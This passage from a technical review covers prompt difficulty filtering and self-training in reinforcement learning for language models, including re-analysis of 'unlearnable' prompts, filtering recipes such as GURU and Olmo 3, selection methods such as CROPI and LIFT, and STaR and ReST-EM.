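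### Prompts that seemed unlearnable

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, used difficulty labels to study whether a policy learns a hard prompt through reinforcement learning once it starts finding correct answers. They called a prompt hard if the starting policy solved it less than 10 percent of the time. They called a hard prompt "unlearnable" if the policy produced at least one correct rollout during training but still had a pass rate below 10 percent at the end, estimated from 32 rollouts. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only prompts that met the definition in all three runs.

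Across three models, 17 to 30 percent of the hard prompts were unlearnable by this definition. A further 24 to 47 percent had no correct rollout in at least one run, so Chen and colleagues left them out of the unlearnable group. Of the prompts they could classify, roughly half were learnable and half were unlearnable.

Chen and colleagues tested whether GRPO saw too few correct answers to learn from these prompts. They sampled more rollouts and reused old successes so that every group of eight had exactly one correct answer, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts remained. It also remained when they fine-tuned the model on a larger model's correct solutions. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone, with groups of 64, barely raised their reward. Removing the drift penalty or loosening the clipping didn't help either.

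Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients from correct rollouts and found that those from unlearnable prompts had little in common with those from other prompts, so progress on the other prompts may not have carried over. A judge model also rated the reasoning in correct rollouts from unlearnable prompts as worse, which suggests that some correct answers came from flawed shortcuts. Training on similar problems or on subproblems brought little improvement. They conclude that the models represent these problems badly and that reinforcement learning has trouble fixing this. They also acknowledge that any threshold leaves some prompts near the boundary.

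### Measuring the same prompts again

Chakma and colleagues re-examined this finding using Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the three models in the original study, and 1,023 MATH prompts. They did five GRPO training runs, sampling eight responses per prompt. The runs were shorter than the originals and used a lower token limit, so they were not an exact replication.

The prompts that Chen and colleagues had called unlearnable did improve, so "slow to learn" describes them better. In the main run, their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for learnable prompts and 0.380 for easy ones. Measured with 256 rollouts per prompt before and after training, their pass rates rose by an average of 0.123 to 0.131, depending on the run. This put their average pass rate above the 0.1 threshold that had defined them as unlearnable.

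The set of unlearnable prompts was much less stable than the difference in learning speed. Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 rollouts per prompt from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and found 292 prompts with pass rates of 0.1 or less. Like the original study, they then removed prompts for which training had produced no correct rollout. Using any single training run, this left between 145 and 150 prompts. Using all five runs, it left 74 if they removed every prompt with no correct rollout in at least one run, and 228 if they removed only those with no correct rollout in all five.

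A rough calculation shows why the choice of rule matters so much. Each prompt came up about 6.7 times per run, for about 53 rollouts. If its pass rate stayed at 0.02, it would go without a success in 34 percent of runs. Over five runs, it would have an 88 percent chance of failing every rollout in at least one run, but less than a 1 percent chance of doing so in all five.

The stricter removal rule produced the 74-prompt set by excluding 218 prompts labelled "no reward". When Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 more rollouts for each excluded prompt, the model solved 116 of the 218 prompts at least once. A lack of success during training was therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't solve a prompt.

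Requiring several runs to agree removes many hard prompts along with the noise. If prompts with pass rates below 0.1 count as hard, one measurement with 32 rollouts correctly labels a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.08 as hard 75 percent of the time, but five independent measurements all do so only 24 percent of the time. As a developer adds more runs, the rule keeps only prompts with pass rates increasingly close to zero, and the "no reward" rule eventually removes those too. Compared with labels from 128 rollouts, the set of prompts that all five runs labeled as hard was 98 percent correct but contained only 54 percent of the hard prompts.

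Most of the disagreement between training runs came from sampling. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 rollouts per prompt, agreement was 0.80 between two measurements of the same checkpoint and 0.75 between separately trained models, so sampling alone could produce about 81 percent of the disagreement between runs.

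### How many rollouts a stable label needs

Chakma and colleagues also built a model to predict how many rollouts a stable set requires. They used the 128-rollout counts to estimate how true pass rates were distributed across the prompts, then calculated how often two independent measurements would put the same prompts below 0.1.

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement between two measurements |
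|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 |

An agreement of 0.63 means that two sets of 100 prompts would share about 77. The last two figures go beyond the 128 rollouts used to fit the model, and Chakma and colleagues advise against relying on them without further measurement. They tested the model by recording predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data. The predictions were 0.81 and 0.84, and the measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, both within the predicted ranges.

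Adding rollouts can reduce agreement. Predicted agreement was 0.74 with ten rollouts and 0.72 with nineteen, because both rules allow at most one success, which makes the effective threshold 1/10 in the first case and 1/19 in the second. Agreement also depends on how the developer uses the rollouts. A single estimate from 128 rollouts had an agreement of 0.88, but requiring four separate estimates from 32 rollouts to agree reduced it to 0.79.

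These figures apply to one model, one dataset and one threshold. A dataset with few prompts near the threshold would need fewer rollouts. Here, 242 rollouts per prompt would have been more than four times the number each prompt received during a training run.

Uneven sampling also weakened the evidence from gradients. The median unlearnable prompt had 8 correct rollouts out of 200 to average, while the median easy prompt had 65. Averaging fewer rollouts leaves more noise, which makes gradients look less alike. With these uneven samples, gradients from easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable prompts. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and they were probably the easier ones. A real difference seems to remain,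 but its cause is unknown.

### Do unstable labels harm training?

A filter can choose different prompts each time and still produce an equally good model. Chakma and colleagues tested this by training five times on each of five versions of their dataset. One version left out prompts labeled hard in all five earlier runs, and another left out prompts labeled hard in at least one. Two control versions left out the same numbers of prompts, chosen at random.

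To measure what each version lost, they calculated how often each prompt would produce a mixed group of eight and added up the results. This total is the "usable signal" in the table.

| Training set | Prompts kept | Usable signal removed | Accuracy on 500 new problems | Accuracy on 2,000 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,023 | 0% | 31.40% | 45.06% |
| Without prompts that all five runs labeled hard | 805 | 5.0% | 31.20% | 44.99% |
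| Random removal of the same number | 805 | 21.8% | 31.21% | 44.74% |
| Without prompts that any run labeled hard | 619 | 27.6% | 30.95% | 44.98% |
| Random removal of the same number | 619 | 39.9% | 30.83% | 44.48% |

The broader filter removed more than five times as much signal as the narrower one, but the resulting models differed by only 0.25 points on the smaller test and 0.01 on the larger. The 95 percent confidence interval for the broader filter's effect relative to the narrower one ran from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 0.52 on the smaller test, and from a loss of 0.30 to a gain of 0.28 on the larger.

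Chakma and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of at least 0.91 points on the smaller test. Given the observed variation between runs, it could probably have detected 0.57 points. The results make a large difference between these two filters unlikely in this set-up, but they don't show that the filters are equally good. The experiment did detect a loss from randomly removing 404 prompts, which lowered accuracy by almost 0.6 points on both tests, and neither confidence interval included zero.

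Two features of the experiment's design limit what it can show about offline filtering. The labels came from models that had already finished training, so the filters removed prompts that were still hard at the end. A filter based on the starting model would also remove prompts that the policy could have learned during training. The training program also kept sampling until each batch had 32 mixed groups, so all five versions received a similar amount of signal per step. As a result, any rollouts saved by filtering would not show up as higher accuracy.

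In one self-training study, difficulty labels based on a few rollouts also worked almost as well as labels based on many. *HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimated each problem's difficulty from three rollouts and scores from a model that judges each step of a solution, then used the estimates to decide which problems should get more rollouts. These labels matched those from 100 rollouts more than 70 percent of the time in each of three difficulty classes. After three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 47.5 percent with the three-rollout labels, 47.9 percent with the 100-rollout labels, and 45.7 percent when every problem got the same number of rollouts.

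A developer can also save rollouts by stopping early on prompts whose difficulty is already clear. Chakma and colleagues tried this with 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt. It used an average of 20.3 rollouts per prompt, compared with a fixed 32, and reduced disagreement with a more thorough measurement from 6.7 to 4.9 percent. Using these labels to choose prompts during training changed the resulting models' accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

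## Filtering prompts before reinforcement learning

Most published recipes for offline filtering follow the same basic procedure but differ in which model supplies the labels and which pass rates a prompt can have and still be kept.

### The filtering algorithm

Suppose a developer has a pool of prompts with checkable answers and a model M to supply the labels. The filter works as follows.

1. Remove duplicates, overlong prompts and prompts with invalid reference answers.
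2. Sample k rollouts from M for each remaining prompt x.
3. Run the verifier, count the correct rollouts, c(x), and estimate the pass rate as p̂(x) = c(x)/k.
4. Keep x if α ≤ p̂(x) ≤ β, where α and β are the ends of the chosen band.
5. If one subject dominates the remaining prompts, keep only a sample of it.
6. Freeze the list and begin reinforcement learning.

Cheng and colleagues built GURU, a collection of training prompts in six subjects, in much this way. They started with about 685,000 prompts. Many math and programming datasets contain problems copied from the same sources, so whenever one question's text appeared inside another's, they deleted the shorter question. This removed 27 percent of the math prompts and 7.5 percent of the programming ones. Looser measures of similarity also flagged different problems that shared a template. After further cleaning and sampling, 209,600 prompts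 remained, and the difficulty filter cut these to 91,900. Labeling the prompts for difficulty took 16 rollouts per prompt from each of two models, or about 6.7 million rollouts in total.

The number of rollouts per prompt limits how accurately a filter can select prompts within a pass-rate band. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a report by Motif Technologies, describes a band for math problems that runs from just above 0 up to 0.8, with five rollouts per prompt. The filter therefore keeps every prompt with one to four successes. It has a 41 percent chance of keeping a prompt whose true pass rate is 0.9, which is above the band, and a 77 percent chance of discarding one whose true pass rate is 0.05, which is within it.

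### Which model supplies the labels

The most direct choice of model for filtering prompts is the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning will start. For the 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, the developers sampled eight rollouts per prompt from that checkpoint, at the same temperature as in training. They removed prompts that the model solved six or more times. When they compared reinforcement learning from two starting points, they filtered the data separately for each.

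Motif's developers also used the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. They took their math and programming problems from GURU, which includes pass rates from a larger model, and used those pass rates to shrink the pool before generating their own rollouts. *VeriGraph* (2026), which describes an agent for data analysis, and *AgentOmnia* (2026), a Huawei Cloud report on agents that use software tools, both took labels from the supervised fine-tuned policy.

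Filtering takes less compute when it reuses results from another model. Olmo's developers lacked the time and compute to filter prompts again for their 32-billion-parameter model, so they reused the list they had filtered for the 7-billion-parameter one. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, trained a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They filtered one of their programming datasets using the rollouts that came with it, which were from an older conventional model, CodeLlama-Instruct. Like GRPO, their training method subtracts the group's average reward, so a group whose rollouts all get the same reward provides little or no training signal.

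Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They labeled the prompts using two other models, a weak one to identify easy prompts and a strong one to identify broken ones.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that uses a trained classifier instead of pass rates. The developers assumed that capable models give divergent answers to difficult questions and consistent answers to easy ones. They had a language model judge which of two questions was harder, trained the classifier on these judgments, and used it to select prompts for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

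| Recipe | Source of labels | Rollouts per prompt | Prompts kept | Amount kept | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (weak) and Qwen3-30B (strong) | 16 from each | Weak model solves at most 14 of 16; strong model solves at least 1 and no fewer than the weak one | 91,900 of 209,600 (44%) | Easy prompts add little; the others may have faulty answers or rewards |
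| *Olmo 3*, 7B | Starting checkpoint | 8 | 0 to 5 successes | About 105,000 in the final mix | More learning per sample |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, math and code | Starting checkpoint | 5 | 1 to 4 successes | — | Avoids groups with zero advantage |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, instruction following | Starting checkpoint | 5 | 1 or 2 successes | — | Favors instructions that challenge the model |
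| *VeriGraph* | Policy after fine-tuning | 8 | 1 to 6 successes (band 0.1 to 0.8) | — | Avoids prompts that are mastered or unsolvable |
| *AgentOmnia* | Policy after fine-tuning | — | 0 to 80%, sampled evenly by difficulty | 5,000 tasks | Matches tasks to the policy's ability |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, AceCode | CodeLlama-Instruct | — | Prompts with uncertain rewards | 11,937 of about 89,000 (13%) | Unanimous rewards are uninformative |
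| Ahmadi and colleagues, KodCode | Weaker of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | — | Mixed results, then the harder part of these | 2,695 of about 10,000 (27%) | Favors hard problems that still have mixed results |

The share of prompts that pass a difficulty filter depends heavily on the subject. In GURU, 76 percent of the programming prompts passed, but only 11 percent of the science prompts. Cheng and colleagues were stricter with science because they considered both its data and its verifier, a small language model, less reliable. They kept a science prompt only if the strong model's pass rate was at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's.

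Cheng and colleagues also removed math prompts that the strong model solved at least 75 percent of the time if its lead over the weak model was 6/16 or less. This rule would remove a prompt that the weak model solved 8 times out of 16 and the strong model 13 times, even though the weak model's pass rate was one half. They treated the gap between the two models as an estimate of how much a policy could still learn from a prompt, which is a different criterion from how often the prompt gives GRPO a mixed group.

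### Balanced bands and bands that lean hard

Bae and colleagues distinguish balanced bands, which are symmetric around 0.5 (such as 0.2 to 0.8), from skewed ones, which cut off only the easy or only the hard side (such as 0 to 0.6). The 20 to 80 percent range that Lambert describes as common is balanced, but most bands in the table lean toward hard prompts.

Pass rates usually rise during training, which explains this preference better than GRPO's advantage formula does. The formula gives prompts with pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8 the same total weight, so it doesn't account for the preference. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by nine. A prompt that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.5, and its chance of producing both successes and failures in a group of eight responses rises from 57 to 99 percent. A prompt that starts at 0.8 rises to 0.97, and its chance of a mixed group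 falls from 83 to 20 percent. Only mixed groups provide a training signal, so a hard prompt can become more useful as training goes on, while an easy one soon provides little.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, trained on sets of prompts with different average pass rates. A set centered on 0.75 led to lower final accuracy, and one centered on 0.25 led to slightly higher accuracy but took longer to train. They also found that a narrow spread of difficulty gave faster improvement at first than a wide one, but a lower final result. A developer with little compute may therefore prefer a balanced band of difficulty, and one planning a long run may want more hard prompts.

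*S²R* (2025), which trains models to check and correct their own answers, reports the most stable results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a band of 0.1 to 0.7. But it samples rollouts and filters prompts again in every iteration, so the same band may not work best for a list of prompts fixed before training.

Whether to keep prompts with no successes is a separate decision. *AgentOmnia* keeps them because its training method can use them. Each task comes with a successful sequence of actions. If every rollout in a group fails, the training program replays the beginning of that sequence and lets the policy continue from there. In the first pass over the data, the program might add 20 percent of the sequence at a time until a rollout succeeds or the retries run out. As the policy improves, the program shortens the replayed part, so the policy has to do more of the task itself.

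The Olmo developers kept never-solved prompts without any such help. Their training program discards unanimous groups, so these prompts use generation time but don't contribute to updates until the policy solves them at least once. The developers did halve the number of prompts from eight types of synthetic task, including grid puzzles and integration problems, because the filter's results showed that the model especially struggled with them.

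### Why filter once instead of during training

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes unanimous groups during training. Its "dynamic sampling" generates more groups than a batch needs, discards those with no reward signal and trains on the rest. According to *Olmo 3*, DAPO generated rollouts for three times as many prompts as each batch used.

Those extra rollouts add a lot of compute because generation usually takes far more than the update that follows. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, generating rollouts took about 14 times as much compute as training on them, and for the 32-billion-parameter model it took about 5 times as much. The Motif developers filtered prompts once before training because they considered dynamic sampling an inefficient use of generation. They also expected a matched set of prompts to make early training more stable.

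A simple calculation shows when a single pass saves rollouts. Suppose the pool has N prompts, a share u of them always produce unanimous groups, and training uses groups of G rollouts. Labeling the pool takes N·k rollouts. Without labels, each pass over the pool wastes u·N·G. The two costs are equal after

k / (u·G) passes

If labeling and training both use eight rollouts per prompt and half the pool is uninformative, labeling the pool first saves as many rollouts as it uses after two training passes. With five rollouts for labeling, this takes 1.25 passes. If training will cover only part of a large pool, labeling all of it first would take more rollouts than discarding uninformative groups during training. The calculation also assumes that pass rates stay the same, which favors labeling once before training.

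Labels have other advantages that the formula leaves out, since other developers can reuse them, as the Motif team did with GURU's, and a filter can run before training occupies the hardware. Developers can also combine the two approaches. The developers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained it on a filtered list and still discarded unanimous groups during training. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar combination for a scientific model. Its developers ranked prompts by how close their pass rates over eight rollouts were to intermediate success, kept 2,000 for each type of task, and then applied dynamic sampling.

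### Adding diversity to difficulty

A filter based only on pass rates judges each prompt separately. If a pool contains a hundred versions of the same problem, all with a pass rate of 0.5, it keeps them all. Tang and colleagues therefore remove similar prompts before they measure difficulty. (They call their method DEPO, a name that another method in this field also uses.)

They represent each prompt by the vector that the model's final layer produces at the prompt's last token, then compute the similarity between every pair of prompts. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, gives each prompt i a weight w_i for how representative it is of the pool. The method then looks for a subset Y that maximizes

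det(S_Y) × the product of w_i over all prompts in Y

where S_Y is the matrix of similarities within the subset. The determinant rewards variety. For two prompts with similarity s, it equals 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s = 0.9 and 0.99 when s = 0.1. Finding the best subset exactly would take too long, so the program builds one greedily.

Only the prompts in this subset need rollouts. Tang and colleagues then sample from them with probabilities proportional to

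exp(−(p̂ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the center of the desired difficulty range and σ its spread. This works like a band with soft edges. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, for example, a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0 or 1 has about 14 percent of the weight of a prompt at 0.5.

The method was tested on about 17,000 math problems, of which it kept 20 percent. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

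| Model | All prompts | Selected 20% | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.2 | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.4 |

Training on the selected prompts worked almost as well as training on the full set, but it took 99 or 100 percent of the original time. Each run generated as many rollouts as before, because the policy trained on each selected prompt more often. The time savings that Tang and colleagues report come from a separate component that skips rollouts during training. With that component, training the first model took 40 percent of the original rollouts and 57 percent of the original time, and the model scored 61.1.

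Difficulty contributed more than diversity. Removing the difficulty step lowered the complete method's average on three math benchmarks by 2.1 points, while removing the diversity step lowered it by 0.6. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Tang and colleagues used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint from each run. They did this for every method, so the comparisons are fairer than the individual scores.

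### Choosing prompts by their influence

Pass rates also contain no information about which skills a developer wants to improve. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score a training prompt by how much learning from it should help on a set of target problems. Their method, CROPI, starts from the inner product of two gradients:

influence of x on x′ = ⟨∇J(x), ∇J(x′)⟩

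Here J(x) is the policy's expected reward on training prompt x, and J(x′) is its expected reward on target problem x′. If training takes a small step of size η in the direction that increases J(x), J(x′) changes by about η times this product. Training on x should therefore help with x′ if the score is positive and hurt if it is negative.

Generating new rollouts to compute these gradients would be slow. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating a batch of rollouts took 320 seconds, while computing the gradients and updating the model took 36. Zhu and colleagues therefore sample rollouts once, from the initial policy, and reuse them. To adjust for later changes in the policy, they weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the initial one.

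Each gradient has one entry per model parameter, so the program keeps a random subset of the entries and compresses these further with a random projection. It then scores each prompt by the cosine similarity between its compressed gradient and the average gradient for the target problems. If there are several target sets, it ranks the prompts for each set and adds up the reciprocals of each prompt's ranks. With two sets, a prompt ranked first for one and tenth for the other scores 1.1, while a prompt ranked second for both scores 1.

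In each phase, CROPI trains on the top 10 percent of prompts, usually for 200 steps, then scores the whole pool again with the new policy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring took 1.2 hours per phase on eight H100 processors, and training took 5.2 hours. On the target benchmarks, learning was 2.66 times as fast with CROPI as with GRPO on the full dataset, counted in steps, and about 2.16 times as fast when Zhu and colleagues included the scoring time. The scoring time doesn't include the initial rollouts for the pool of 47,000 problems.

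After 1,000 steps, CROPI averaged 70.3 percent on the two target benchmarks, while training on the full dataset averaged 69.4. On four other benchmarks, the averages were 29.6 and 27.1. The second comparison is more convincing because the target problems (up to 100) came from the target benchmarks' test sets. A baseline that selected prompts by influence once for the whole run averaged 68.7 on the target benchmarks and 26.3 on the others, so repeating the scoring seems to matter at least as much as the score itself.

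CROPI chose prompts that were easier for the current policy than most pass-rate bands favoring hard prompts would allow. On the 100 highest-scoring prompts for one target benchmark, the current policy's pass rate rose from 0.75 to 0.87 during training. The initial policy's pass rate on the prompts chosen at each stage fell from 0.75 to about 0.53, so CROPI did choose harder problems as the policy improved.

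CROPI permanently excludes prompts whose initial rollouts all succeed or all fail, because they provide no gradient to score. This left about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. CROPI rescores the remaining problems in every phase, but a problem that the initial policy never solved stays out even if the current policy can solve it.

### Scoring the start of a single answer

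Both methods need many rollouts and an answer key. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, use neither. Their method, LIFT, has the policy begin one answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and measures how much the question affects it. The score adds up the following over the first K tokens:

log [probability of the token with the question / probability of the token without it]

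With or without the question, the model conditions on the answer's earlier tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.1 without it, the token adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the prompt's total. A token that is equally likely either way adds nothing. LIFT keeps the prompts with the highest totals.

Jiang and colleagues choose K by generating longer answers for a random tenth of the pool and finding the length at which the total reaches 90 or 95 percent of its full value, typically around 300 tokens. Later tokens add little to the total, partly because about a fifth of the answers ended in a loop of repeated text, which the model could predict without the question.

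For a pool of 1,389 math problems, LIFT generated 0.51 million tokens with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SHIFT, an earlier method that scores a complete answer by changes in the model's internal activations, generated 1.71 million. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes longer answers, LIFT generated 1.10 million tokens and SHIFT generated 10.05 million. Estimating pass rates with 16 complete rollouts per problem would take about 16 times as many tokens as SHIFT if the answers were equally long.

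| Model | Prompts selected | LIFT | Random | All 1,389 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 56 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

These accuracies are averages over six math benchmarks and four training runs. Training on the 2 to 4 percent of prompts selected by LIFT matched or exceeded training on the full dataset, but random selection came close. For the DeepSeek model, LIFT's lead over random selection was 0.2 and 0.5 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. With a smaller pool of 350 problems, training on seven prompts chosen by LIFT gave an accuracy of 36.0, compared with 36.7 for seven random prompts and 39.4 for the full pool. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from training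 on a few prompts many times, and the choice of prompts added little.

LIFT also selects many prompts that an ordinary pass-rate filter would remove. Nine of the 28 prompts it chose for the Qwen model had no successes in 16 rollouts, as did 16 of the 28 it chose for the DeepSeek model. LIFT's score measures how strongly a question shapes the answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so the score can't distinguish a prompt that will soon produce mixed groups from one that the policy will keep failing.

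## Filtering a model's own answers in self-training

Offline filtering selects prompts, while self-training selects the policy's own answers. One round of self-training works as follows.

1. The current policy writes k rollouts for each prompt.
2. The verifier marks each rollout right or wrong.
3. The training program keeps the correct rollouts and discards the rest.
4. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the kept rollouts, usually over many gradient steps.
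5. The fine-tuned model writes the rollouts for the next round.

The prompts usually stay the same throughout. The methods differ mainly in how long they fine-tune on one set of rollouts and which model the fine-tuning starts from.

### STaR and its successors

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* to teach a model to reason before answering. They had many questions with known answers but very little written reasoning. After seeing about ten worked examples, the model wrote a rationale (a step-by-step argument) and an answer for each question, always choosing the most likely next token. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the new model to write the next set of rationales.

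In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so progress stops when it no longer solves any new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. For each failed question, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If the model now reaches that answer, the program adds the new rationale to the training set without the hint.

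The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 68.8 percent without rationalization and 72.5 percent with it. It scored 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers alone, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-J scored 10.1 percent without rationalization and 10.7 percent with it. Rationalization added 8.5 percent of the training questions on CommonsenseQA but just 0.5 percent on GSM8K.

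Later work mostly stopped using hints. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found in early tests that rationalization produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) turned rationalization off for math because it lowered accuracy.

*Rejection sampling fine-tuning* (RFT, 2023) uses several random samples instead of the single most likely answer and runs the loop only once. Singh and colleagues report that on GSM8K, RFT helped larger models less.

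*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), also from 2023, works on small batches. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, then trains on the ones with the highest reward before moving on to the next batch. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as keeping one response per prompt, while other versions keep every correct one.

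*ReST*, or reinforced self-training, was designed for rewards that can take many values. It generates one large set of responses and fine-tunes on it several times, each time raising the minimum reward a response needs to be included. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and then 0.8, a response with a reward of 0.6 is used in the first fine-tuning run but not the second. If every reward is either 0 or 1, raising the threshold between those values doesn't change which responses are selected.

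Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for such rewards and called the result *ReST-EM*. In each round, they fine-tune the original model once and leave out human-written answers.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | How long the kept rollouts stay fixed | Where fine-tuning starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | One round: 40 gradient steps at first, then 20% more each round | Original model, every round |
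| RFT | Several | The whole of its only round | No later rounds |
| RAFT | Several | One batch of prompts | Current model |
| ReST | Several | Several fine-tuning runs with rising thresholds | Latest model |
| ReST-EM | 32 for math, 64 for code | One round, until the reward on validation problems stops improving | Original model, every round |

ReST-EM raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH by 5.9 points for a small model and 6.3 for a large one. Fine-tuning on the models' own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions may be closer to what it would already write.

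Researchers still disagree about whether to restart from the original model or continue training the current one. Singh and colleagues found that both approaches gave similar accuracy on the programming problems used for training, but restarting did much better on a different programming benchmark. Koh and colleagues found that continuing raised STaR's average accuracy from 73.6 to 79.0 percent. Much of that gain came from one causal reasoning dataset, where accuracy rose from 53.4 to 94.2 percent. On the other five datasets in their main experiment, the average rose from 70.4 to 72.2 percent. They tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that restarting preserves other skills.

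### ReST-EM as expectation maximization

Singh and colleagues derive their method from expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating unobserved data and fitting a model to the estimate. Here the unobserved data are correct solutions. Let π be the policy, p(x) its pass rate on prompt x, and q any probability distribution over correct answers to x. With a reward of 0 or 1, Jensen's inequality gives

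log p(x) ≥ −D(q ‖ π)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two steps of EM take turns raising the right-hand side.

The expectation step keeps the policy fixed and finds the best q, which is the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers:

q(y | x) = r(x, y)·π(y | x) / p(x)

Generating rollouts and discarding the wrong ones draws samples from this distribution, q. The maximization step keeps q fixed and changes the policy to make answers from q as probable as possible. This step is supervised fine-tuning on the kept rollouts.

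Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to two correct answers and a total of 0.7 to wrong answers. The pass rate is 0.3, and q assigns 2/3 and 1/3 to the two correct answers. A policy that matched q exactly would always answer correctly. If both steps were exact, the average of log p(x) over the prompts could never fall from one round to the next. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because it uses a limited number of samples and the policy may be unable to match q on every prompt at once.

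The formula for q divides by the pass rate, which gives every solvable prompt the same total weight. The training objective in *Beyond Human Data* leaves out this division, so each prompt's weight is proportional to its pass rate. This version still follows from EM, but it maximizes the average pass rate instead of the average log pass rate. The choice matters most for hard prompts. Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the average log pass rate as raising one from 0.5 to 1, but only a fiftieth as much to the average pass rate.

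### Policy gradients and stale samples

Without the division, the first step of fine-tuning on correct rollouts is also a step of reinforcement learning. The gradient of the pass rate is

∇p(x) = E[r(x, y)·∇log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the current policy

A failed rollout gets a reward of 0 and adds nothing to the average gradient, while a successful one gets a reward of 1 and adds its ordinary fine-tuning gradient. Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out for STaR, and *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes RAFT-type methods in the same way.

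The match is exact, up to a constant factor, only if the rollouts come from the policy's own distribution and the program keeps every correct one. STaR generates only the most likely answer, and ReST-EM samples at a temperature of 0.7 and caps the number of solutions per problem, so neither meets these conditions.

After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the training answers. If the old model gave an answer a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.4, the current model would write it twice as often. A policy gradient that reuses the answer corrects for this by weighting it by the importance ratio, 0.4/0.2 = 2, while ordinary fine-tuning keeps the weight at 1.

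When a policy always solves a prompt, its pass rate can't rise, so ∇p(x) is zero. Each correct rollout still makes its own wording more likely, but these effects cancel out over many fresh rollouts. With a fixed set of old samples, every pass reinforces the same few rollouts, so fine-tuning can keep changing the policy until it reproduces those texts.

Wei Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of correcting for samples generated by an earlier version of the model. They trained with RAFT on about 860,000 math problems, sampling four rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts at a time. Their variant, RAFT++, multiplies each token's contribution by its importance ratio and clips updates as GRPO does.

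The correction increased average accuracy on three math benchmarks from 52.3 to 56.1 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 25.9 to 27.6 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With importance ratios but no clipping, the Qwen model did worse than with plain RAFT, probably because a few very large ratios made the updates unstable.

### The bias toward easy prompts

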